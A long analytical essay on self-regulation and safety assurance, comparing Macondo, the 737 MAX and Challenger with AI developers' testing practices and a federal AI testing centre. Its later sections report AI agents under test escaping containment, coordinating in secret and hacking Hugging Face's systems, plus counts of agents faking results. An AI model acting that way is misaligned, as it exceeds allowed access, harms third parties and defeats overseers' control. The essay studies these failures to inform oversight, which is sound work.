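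BP planned to set the plug in seawater, so the crew first had to replace heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater, which reduced the pressure holding back the oil and gas. Until the plug was in place, BP relied on the cement at the bottom as the only barrier inside the well. Neither the regulations nor the agency's staff addressed this.

The agency also let BP test parts of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed that should close off a runaway well, at lower pressures than the rules normally required. These exemptions were consistent with industry practice. In mid-April the agency approved three successive applications for the final casing, despite fairly obvious errors in them. All three gave a cement volume of 26 barrels, when BP planned to pump 60 and the agency's own rules would have required far more than 26. The errors had no consequences for the well, but their approval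 suggests that the review was not thorough. MMS staff did sometimes refuse requests, as on 10 March, when they did not let BP delay a scheduled test of the blowout preventer.

MMS never reviewed several of the decisions that mattered most. BP did not have to tell the agency that the cement would be foamed with nitrogen or report any tests of the mixture, though some of Halliburton's tests had shown that the design was unstable. No rule covered centralisers, the devices that keep the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. BP submitted its predictions of underground pressure, as the rules required, but MMS staff did not review them.

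The chief counsel thought the most notable gap was the lack of any rule on negative pressure tests, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaks in. Industry experts agreed that the test was crucial for a well like Macondo. BP told the agency that it would run one, and it did, but the agency had no requirements for how to run the test or what counted as a pass.

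In some cases, MMS failed to enforce rules that did exist. Parts of the blowout preventer had gone almost ten years without recertification, although the rules called for an inspection every three to five years. MMS inspectors did not note this in their 1 April inspection, possibly because the item was missing from their checklist. MMS staff also recognised risks in some features of the well's design but did not suggest changes, because they saw their role as checking compliance with specific requirements. One worried that he would be blamed if he recommended a design and it caused problems.

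### How far the conflict contributed

The companies made the immediate errors. The cement failed to seal the well. The negative pressure test clearly showed oil and gas leaking into the well, but BP's supervisors on the rig misread it, apparently in part because they accepted an implausible explanation from experienced members of Transocean's crew. Rig workers then missed more signals in the final hour before the blowout. The chief counsel traced all the technical failures to poor management by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and wrote that putting more inspectors on the rig "would not have prevented this blowout".

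A separate federal investigation also put nearly all the blame on the companies. According to the American Geosciences Institute's summary of a hearing, one congressman was disappointed by that finding, while Michael Bromwich, the head of the MMS's successor, said the disaster was not a governmental failure. Bromwich's agency had helped run the investigation, so the Commission's independent account deserves more weight.

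The Commission criticized the government more harshly. Its co-chair Bob Graham said regulators lacked expertise and were "consistently outmatched", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. He also said the agency's conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety". The Macondo permits fit his complaint about expertise better than the one about revenue. The official who allowed the deep plug did not understand the equipment BP cited to justify it. An agency with the same staff and rules but no interest in royalties would probably have allowed it too.

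There is plenty of evidence of capture at the MMS, but it comes from offices that did not supervise Macondo. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) described a culture of accepting gifts from oil companies at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana, though most of the gift-taking predated 2007. In a 2006 email, an inspector said that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". In 2008 another carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. The inspector general had also reported in 2008 on officials who did not inspect rigs but sold the oil that companies handed over in place of cash royalties. They modified 121 of 718 bid packages, and all but three of the changes benefited the oil companies, according to a summary on The Black Vault. The chief counsel found no evidence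 that ethical lapses played any role in the blowout.

The conflict of duties could have done more harm before anyone drilled the well, when the MMS was writing its rules. Stricter rules would have slowed the drilling that the government's revenue depended on. But the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling advised against blaming the agency alone, because industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support tighter requirements and better-funded regulators. Many of them also cared about jobs and energy supply, so an agency responsible only for safety might have met much the same resistance.

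A compulsory safety-management programme might also have failed to save the well. It should have made BP assess the risks of its last-minute changes, which BP did not do adequately. But BP already had its own mandatory engineering policies and no systematic way to check whether its engineers followed them. A legal requirement would have needed inspectors who could check BP's practices as well as its paperwork.

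In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan studied the break-up of the MMS after the spill and found that formally dividing its missions had little effect on how the people responsible for them worked together. If combining these duties had distorted their daily decisions, one might expect separating them to have changed more. Graham and his co-chair, William Reilly, offered a different explanation, that the separation had not gone far enough. On the available evidence, the conflict probably helped keep the rules weak, but the companies' mistakes and the agency's lack of expertise explain much more of what happened at Macondo.

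### Testing AI inside the Commerce Department

The US government's main centre for testing frontier AI models belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. It is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Super intelligence", or SI, is now the administration's term for AI in general. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency.

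NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official page, lists its duties. The center is "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates whether their models pose risks to national security, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also represents American interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments, and works to ensure American dominance of international standards.

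These duties conflict. If CAISSI found that a leading American model gave substantial help to people trying to make biological weapons, publishing the finding would warn the public, but it would also give foreign governments a reason to adopt the kind of regulation that CAISSI is supposed to resist. CAISSI therefore has a reason to soften such findings, though this does not show that it has softened any.

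The MMS could refuse a permit, whereas CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release. It had also renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. If CAISI were too lenient, a later investigator would find no bad permit. The leniency would show in what CAISI chose to test, how much it published and how hard it pressed companies that could withdraw.

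CAISSI collects no royalties either, so the closer parallel is the Interior Department's interest in seeing the industry grow. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) says the Commerce Department is setting up a "primary national gateway" for exporting American AI. CAISSI's parent agency has joined the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. NIST's announcement (2026) describes the aim as accelerating AI innovation. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents AI as a race and adds, "We intend to win it."

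The government is an investor in the technology industry too. In October 2026 the Department of Commerce signed letters of intent for research awards of up to $389 million (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies*, 2026). The awards are weak evidence of a conflict of interest because they are for energy semiconductors, which are only distantly related to the models that CAISSI tests. The government also bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, which gives it a more direct interest in demand for computing.

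The US government also buys AI directly from developers. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A department that relies on a model has good reason to want it tested rigorously, but may also be reluctant to lose access to it.

CAISSI's leadership is also close to the White House. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre in about April 2026, and the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. The centre's director had resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The move would take the three officials out of the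 department that promotes AI exports but bring them closer to the politicians who have promised to win the race. After Macondo, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling wanted drilling regulators to have "political autonomy". Congress has yet to settle CAISSI's position in law, though a House committee advanced a bill to do so in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

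There is a good case for keeping the testers close to industry. Leading companies voluntarily let CAISSI evaluate their most capable models before release, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. They would probably share less with a body they regarded as hostile. CAISSI also needs people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the developers or could. The MMS had the same need. Its Lake Charles manager told investigators from the Interior Department Office of Inspector General, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." The office criticised how easily people moved between the industry and the agency, but acknowledged that the agency relied on hiring people with industry experience.

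Even the Commission's investigators, who had no subpoena power, depended on the industry. BP's well team met them repeatedly to explain what had happened, and Chevron tested the cement for them. A government that fears cyberattacks and biological weapons also has reason to want rigorous tests, whatever it hopes to sell abroad.

These points are reasons to hire from industry and stay in regular contact with it, but not to make the people who test models also defend the industry against foreign regulation. Access need not depend on goodwill, either. An aircraft maker that wants a type certificate has to give the FAA its evidence, however well the two get on. CAISI needs the companies' goodwill partly because it has no comparable power.

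## The argument from past failures, premise by premise

Critics who compare AI developers with Boeing or BP often make the comparison in a sentence or two. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In the accidents that critics cite, the company that needed the assurance also controlled it.
2. That control let schedules and commercial pressure weaken the assurance.
3. Companies that control their own assurance tend in general to let it weaken.
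4. Frontier AI developers share the features that mattered in the accidents.
5. So their safety frameworks will weaken too, unless someone independent can refuse release.

The argument does not require anyone to be reckless or dishonest, so pointing out that AI developers employ sincere people who worry about safety does not answer it. The conclusion is a little too strong, because the premises establish only a tendency, which makes weakening likely rather than certain. But most critics need only show that weakening is likely when the harm could be catastrophic.

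Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, were early to draw lessons for AI from the 737 MAX crashes. Jack Clark then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic; Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. They blamed the crashes on weak FAA oversight of Boeing, and concluded that the pressure to hand regulation to private companies is intense even where lives are at stake. They proposed that government license and oversee independent private regulators rather than do all the work itself.

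### Normalisation of deviance

Barkett and colleagues stated the argument most fully in September 2026. They take the idea of the normalisation of deviance from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster. For years beforehand, engineers had seen and openly recorded erosion of the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. But the shuttles kept returning safely, and the erosion came to seem acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the seals could fail in the cold. The schedule had already slipped several times, and by then anyone who wanted to wait had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers, and seven astronauts died.

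In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were competent and believed it was safe. In the rival account, the manager is an "amoral calculator" who decides that the benefits of breaking a safety norm outweigh the drawbacks, and breaks it. The two accounts call for different remedies, because a large enough fine should deter a calculating manager but will do little to deter one who doesn't believe they are violating anything.

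Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind the drift. Production pressure makes safety work seem like a hindrance. Past success gives false assurance because people take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. "Structural secrecy" means that the ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, even if nobody is hiding anything. Finally, oversight loses its independence as regulators and companies get used to working together.

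They find all four in AI development and think the conditions there are worse. NASA had mature procedures and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, but frontier developers are young organisations with no settled standard to drift from, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. The lack of a settled standard also complicates the argument, because an outsider cannot easily tell drift from the normal revision of immature rules.

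They acknowledge that they can offer no "smoking gun", because the full record of a drift exists only after the disaster. They also grant that AI developers are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, and that an AI system's failures are harder to inspect than a worn seal. As a partial test, they propose checking whether companies revise their policies in response to new safety information or to competitors' moves.

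### What AI developers would have to share

Premise 4 is too vague to check until someone says which features mattered. The accidents suggest five:

- The people who make the safety findings answer to those who want release, as Boeing's unit members did.
- The product or plan changes in ways that the overseer never hears about. FAA certification engineers did not learn how far Boeing had extended MCAS, and the MMS saw none of the tests of the cement at Macondo.
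- Those who urge caution carry the burden of proof, as the Morton Thiokol engineers did.
- People explain away early incidents. The maker of the Therac-25 told hospitals that the machine could not have overdosed their patients.
- The overseer has conflicting duties or too little expertise. The MMS had both problems.

AI developers have the first of these features, since their own staff run most of the evaluations and their leaders decide on release. They can also easily make unreported changes, because a typical framework doesn't require outside approval for a new version of a model.

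The evidence on the burden of proof is thinner. Barkett and colleagues write that at AI developers, as at NASA, the burden has shifted onto those arguing for caution. But the works they cite for this are largely theoretical, such as a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Establishing the point for a particular company would require records of its release decisions, like those investigators obtained from NASA.

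Barkett and colleagues cite an early incident from July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating escaped their containment by chaining several exploits, and compromised live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that evaluations can themselves go wrong. But OpenAI published an account of it in August, which the maker of the Therac-25 did not do after its first overdoses. Whether OpenAI explained the incident away depends on what it changed afterwards.

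The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models also has conflicting duties, but Barkett and colleagues are more concerned about expertise. They expect the gap in expertise between developers and any outside body to widen each year, because people learn to evaluate frontier models largely by building them.

### Who controlled the assurance

Premise 1 is true of the accidents only in a limited sense. Boeing did not fully control the certification of the MAX. The FAA at first kept responsibility for most of the certification plans, and its safety engineers and test pilots put 110,000 hours into the project, according to Senate testimony by the FAA official Carl Burleson (Burleson (2019)). That is equivalent to only about eleven people working full time for five years. At Macondo, BP needed the MMS's permission for its well design and for major changes to it.

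Boeing and BP did control the evidence. They ran or commissioned most of the tests, chose the assumptions and largely determined what the government saw. A more accurate premise 1 would therefore be that the company controlled the information the assurance depended on.

The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX and the MMS could have refused BP's permits, but neither did. A power to refuse release may be necessary, but it was not enough in either case. An AI regulator with a veto would still need to know what the developer's tests had found and which tests the developer had not run.

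Premise 2 is harder to establish, because pressure and bad decisions can occur together without one causing the other. Boeing's staff reported undue pressure, but nobody has traced a particular finding on MCAS to it. Pressure can also arise where no company controls its own assurance, as it did at NASA, a government agency with no profits to protect. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2012 investigation by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, which substantiated complaints that FAA managers, whom Boeing did not pay, had overridden their own staff's efforts to hold Boeing accountable. For instance, FAA staff had recommended removing the administrator of Boeing's ODA, and their managers overturned the recommendation. Moving a safety finding out of the company removes one source of pressure, but managers at the outside body can still put pressure on the staff who make the finding.

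Three Mile Island, another of Barkett and colleagues' cases, fits the premise poorly. The operators had got used to handling small faults informally, and when a valve stuck open they could not tell from their instruments what the reactor was doing. This is good evidence that people can normalise workarounds in a system they do not understand, but much weaker evidence about who should certify the system.

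### Counting only the disasters

The problem with premise 3 is that critics chose the cases because they ended badly. Suppose an industry runs 100 safety programmes, 90 with delegation and 10 without, and every programme has a 2% chance of a disastrous failure. The expected number of failures would be 1.8 among the delegated programmes (90 × 0.02) and 0.2 among the rest (10 × 0.02). Delegation would be involved in 90% of the expected failures, even though it had no effect on the risk.

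Delegation could even have made the programmes safer. If it cut the chance of failure to 1% while the other programmes stayed at 2%, the expected number of failures would be 0.9 with delegation and 0.2 without, so about 82% of failures would still involve delegation. A critic who studied only the failures would blame delegation even though it had halved the risk.

Judging whether delegation is dangerous requires comparing failure rates with and without it. The rate without it is hard to estimate for American aviation, because the government has used some form of delegation since the 1920s. Barkett and colleagues recognise the general problem. They chose their cases because investigators had documented them unusually well, and say the cases establish how drift works, "not how often they end in failure".

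They do cite a broader review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found signs of normalised deviance in every sector. But the review covered studies that had applied the concept to dangerous industries. It supports the view that drift is widespread, though it does not show that drift is worse where companies assess themselves.

Audits from before the crashes are less open to the charge of hindsight. Clark and Hadfield describe a 2011 inspector general's report that counted 45 instances in FAA audits from 2005 to 2008 where the agency had missed failures in the certification of safety systems. In one, there was no evidence that anyone had ever performed critical tests on a new engine component. A 2015 report found that an inspector responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff doing the FAA's work had reviewed the work of only nine in a year.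 These reports show that oversight of delegated work was poor well before the MAX, but not how well the FAA would have done the same work itself. They also cover years in which flying in the United States was becoming much safer.

### The defence of delegation

The case for delegation rests mainly on the record of safe flights. Two weeks after the second MAX crash, the acting head of the FAA, Daniel Elwell, told senators that delegation had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs for decades", according to the Associated Press' *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019). Elwell pointed out in *Statement of Daniel K. Elwell* that Congress has continually expanded delegation since creating the FAA in 1958. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained at the hearing about "outsourcing safety", but AIN (2019) noted that six months earlier Congress had passed a law encouraging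 the FAA to use its designees fully.

The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) gives the fullest defence. It was written by five aviation and safety experts whom the transportation secretary appointed after the crashes to review the FAA's aircraft certification process. They report that deaths on air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. This comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it was, because fiscal 1996 was an exceptionally bad year, in which both TWA flight 800 and ValuJet flight 592 crashed, and the figures for American carriers leave out the two MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines. The committee credits the improvement to technology, training, procedures and oversight together. Even so, the FAA was delegating more and more during these years. If company control reliably ruined assurance, the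 accident rate would probably show some sign of it, unless the other improvements were large enough to hide it.

Defenders also doubt that the FAA could do the work itself. Its certification service had about 1,340 staff, compared with some 7,500 private designees. Boeing alone had 1,399 unit members, more than the FAA's entire service. Leff, in *The FAA Is Not to Blame for Letting Boeing Self-Certify*, compares about 400 FAA certification engineers with 45,000 engineers at Boeing, but gives no source. Elwell estimated that replacing the designees would take 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. The Special Committee thought hiring would not solve everything, because engineers who leave industry for the regulator gradually lose touch with the latest technology. Delegating routine work lets the FAA spend its time on what is new or critical to safety.

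That division of labour is reasonable, but it depends on the FAA recognising what is new. MCAS should have received the extra attention, but Boeing presented it as an extension of an old system.

The committee rejected the label "self-certification" as inaccurate because, in its view, delegation adds experts to the FAA's process. It called the delegation system "an appropriate and effective tool" and warned that dismantling it could endanger the safety achieved in recent decades. It also asked a range of specialists whether Boeing would have produced a safer aircraft if it had applied for an entirely new type certificate, and reported that each said no.

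The committee reviewed a process rather than the accidents, and it described its approach as collaborative. Its approval is therefore stronger evidence about the system as a whole than about what happened inside Boeing. The committee also asked the FAA and industry to address concerns about undue pressure, and admitted that commercial priorities can conflict with an ODA's safety work.

Reducing delegation also has drawbacks. Broderick reports in *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation* that approvals of new products have taken longer than ever since Congress required more FAA scrutiny in 2020. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that having officials second-guess every design decision would be "prohibitively expensive", but expresses reservations about delegation. It argues that delegated regulation is closer to laissez-faire than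 the public realises. Customers assume the government has checked the product, so they scrutinise the company less than they would if they knew it was on its own.

Defenders of voluntary AI frameworks can use the point about expertise, which applies to AI at least as well as to aircraft. The safety record does not support their case, because airliners achieved it under binding standards and a regulator that could withdraw the delegation.

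### Evidence that does not start from a disaster

Two studies come closer to testing premise 3, because they compare many ordinary companies. Neither concerns AI or catastrophic accidents.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under formal safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

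The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions to a new system. They assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' more closely.

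Under the old system, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

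This is strong evidence that assessors skew their findings in a company's favor when that company chooses and pays them. It is also a warning about third-party audits, since Gujarat's auditors were outsiders. An AI developer that hires an outside evaluator, sets the terms and can decline to rehire it has much the same arrangement as the plants had.

The experiment is less helpful on who should be able to refuse release. The auditors had no such power under either system, but the state regulator did. In the year before the study, it cut off utilities at least once at about 10% of the plants. Better information probably worked as well as it did because an authority was ready to act on it. Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they cannot say how much each contributed, and they caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. The auditors could also compare a reading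 with a legal limit, whereas AI evaluators often have to judge whether a model gives "meaningful" help. The auditors' quick response to better pay and checking looks more like calculation than the sincere drift Vaughan describes. If AI evaluators resemble those auditors, changing their incentives may do more good than Barkett and colleagues expect from added accountability rules.

The other study concerns a programme that looks more like an AI framework. The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after events that had damaged the industry's reputation, including the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member had to adopt its codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But the companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, in a yearly report signed by the chief executive.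 The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took each facility's emissions from its mandatory reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared the total with what the facility's size and line of business would predict.

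Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable firms and improved no faster. In some of the statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. This method can detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the programme helped its members cut emissions, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

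King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. Without penalties, a poor performer can join to benefit from the group's reputation (adverse selection), and a member can adopt the codes on paper without doing all the work they require (moral hazard). Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, since the whole industry shares the damage when self-regulation fails. All three could affect AI developers, whose public reputations are also partly shared.

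The results can be read in other ways. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, and non-members improved faster after 1990, perhaps because the programme drew attention to them. The codes also covered matters such as emergency planning, which emissions data do not measure. Firms chose whether to join, so this was not an experiment like the one in Gujarat, and King and Lenox call it a single case. They could study it only because the law made every facility publish its emissions, and AI developers publish nothing so comparable.

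By 2002 the industry had responded by replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry representative in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes use pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

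King and Lenox's own example of success was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants. It had few members, they faced little competition, and it had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

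## Deadlines, overruled warnings and pressure on safety staff

The record of pressure on safety staff is newer and patchier for AI developers than for Boeing. It is fullest for OpenAI. Journalists have read internal emails from the company, and it has published an account of the warnings it missed before its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

### What counts as undue pressure

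After the MAX crashes, Congress barred supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with staff who make findings for the FAA. The law defines interference to include threats, harassment and other blatant behaviour that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to sway a finding, as well as giving those staff other duties that conflict with their safety work.

Suppose an evaluator at an AI developer reports that nobody is monitoring a test properly. If her manager replies that the monitoring is adequate and shows her the logs, this is ordinary disagreement, because he is contesting the finding with evidence and she remains free to stand by it. If he accepts the finding but runs the test anyway, because he thinks the risk is small and he has the authority to accept it, he is making a management decision. That decision can be justified if her finding stays on the record as she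 wrote it and his reasons relate to the risk. If he tells her to soften the finding, or lets her know that her bonus depends on the launch date, he is putting undue pressure on her. If he moves her to another team a month later because of what she reported, he is retaliating. Retaliation comes too late to change her finding, but it may lead colleagues who hear about it to soften theirs.

Managers in every industry overrule safety staff, often rightly, but following the proper procedure doesn't guarantee that a warning gets a fair hearing. Barkett and colleagues point out that in all three of their cases, people raised concerns through the appropriate channels and managers overruled them through the appropriate processes. The researchers want companies to record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the chain of command responsible for the deadline.

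The aviation definition also fits AI developers only loosely. A manager who pressures a Boeing unit member is interfering with the government's work, but an AI evaluator usually works only for the developer.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Some months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, who spoke anonymously, the company added no security measures.

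This exchange is the clearest sign so far of a reversed burden of proof at an AI developer. The employees doubted that a safeguard was working, and the executives answered with a release date, which had no bearing on whether the safeguard worked. It is less clearly an example of undue pressure, since nobody is reported to have told the employees to change or withdraw what they had written. It looks more like a management decision made for a poor reason, though the executives may have given better reasons elsewhere.

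Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) left the environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The safeguard the employees had worried about was software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI had this software but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

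It is harder to show that the release schedule contributed. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, so the deadline in the emails may not have applied to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, played a smaller part.

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August describes three earlier signals:

- In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and cases of agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
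- On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The activity that led to Hugging Face began the next day.

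The response on 27 June comes closest to explaining away an early incident. The agents were probing OpenAI's own network, but the responders may have been less alarmed once they traced the activity to a hacking test, where hacking is expected. The maker of the Therac-25 told hospitals that an overdose was impossible, whereas OpenAI's staff investigated and correctly identified the source but underestimated the danger.

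The signal in May is not an example of a reversed burden of proof or of an incident being explained away. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July response did not know that the agents had a message board or understand how much it mattered, although a team in the company had seen some of this activity weeks earlier. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described. OpenAI gives no sign that anyone suppressed the information, and it does not explain the advice on 27 June, so these lapses are not evidence of undue pressure.

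OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how much blame it accepts. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have".

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the *New York Times* that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster. His reply appears in 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the newspaper's article. Employees also told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security make many of the daily security decisions. A company president also has to care about release dates, so when staff warn him about testing, he may have to choose between two of his own responsibilities.

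Complaints about security at OpenAI go back further. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. AsiaOne published the story after OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room. Protecting an office from spies is a different problem from monitoring a test, so the story adds little to the evidence about deadlines.

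### Shorter tests

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests into a single week that May to meet its launch date, and had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the testing team acknowledged that the schedule was tight, while a spokeswoman said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners". The invitations suggest a reversed burden of proof, in which the launch would go ahead unless the tests turned up a reason to stop it. They don't show that the company would have ignored such a reason.

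In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers of OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week for safety checks. Testers of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, had six months. One of them recalled that they found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

OpenAI has a point. Software can make thousands of attempts overnight, so fewer days need not mean fewer tests. Automation helps less when a person needs time to think of an attack that nobody has tried. The shorter schedule for o3 is good evidence of time pressure, but by itself it does not show that the burden of proof was reversed or that an early incident was explained away. Both newspapers also relied heavily on anonymous sources, and developers do not publish testing times in a form that allows a proper comparison.

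### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other developers have also lost control of models they were testing. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during its own safety tests in July 2026. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Google has disclosed a similar escape, according to the *New York Times* article that 杨 summarises.

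Public information about these incidents does not show that any of the three companies reversed the burden of proof or explained away an early incident. Showing either would require evidence of what staff had warned about beforehand and how managers responded, like the emails from OpenAI.

The incidents make it harder to blame OpenAI's management alone. Four companies with different leaders had similar failures within a few months, so the cause may lie partly in the models, which had become better at getting out of test environments than anyone had planned for. A critic can reply that all four companies face the same competitive pressure. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had the most incidents of worrying behaviour, more than ten, but a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*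 gives METR's wider count of 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

### Is OpenAI learning from its failures?

A company that publishes its mistakes may be learning from them. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI linked its own models to the attack on 20 July, told Hugging Face and disclosed the link publicly the next day.

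OpenAI was then under pressure to say more. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that former board member Helen Toner and co-founder John Schulman had both called for details. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August. The report is 37 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week.

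OpenAI also let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who took no payment from the company, describe the visit in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation.

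The investigators studied the agents, mostly over the week of 7 to 13 July. The terms of their investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. So no outsider has published an examination of who at OpenAI received which warnings and why the tests continued, the questions most relevant to undue pressure.

OpenAI's rule changes are more persuasive than its willingness to publish. It now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to stop it unless they could show that it was safe to continue, which restores the burden of proof that safety engineers want. The company has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can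 approve a restart.

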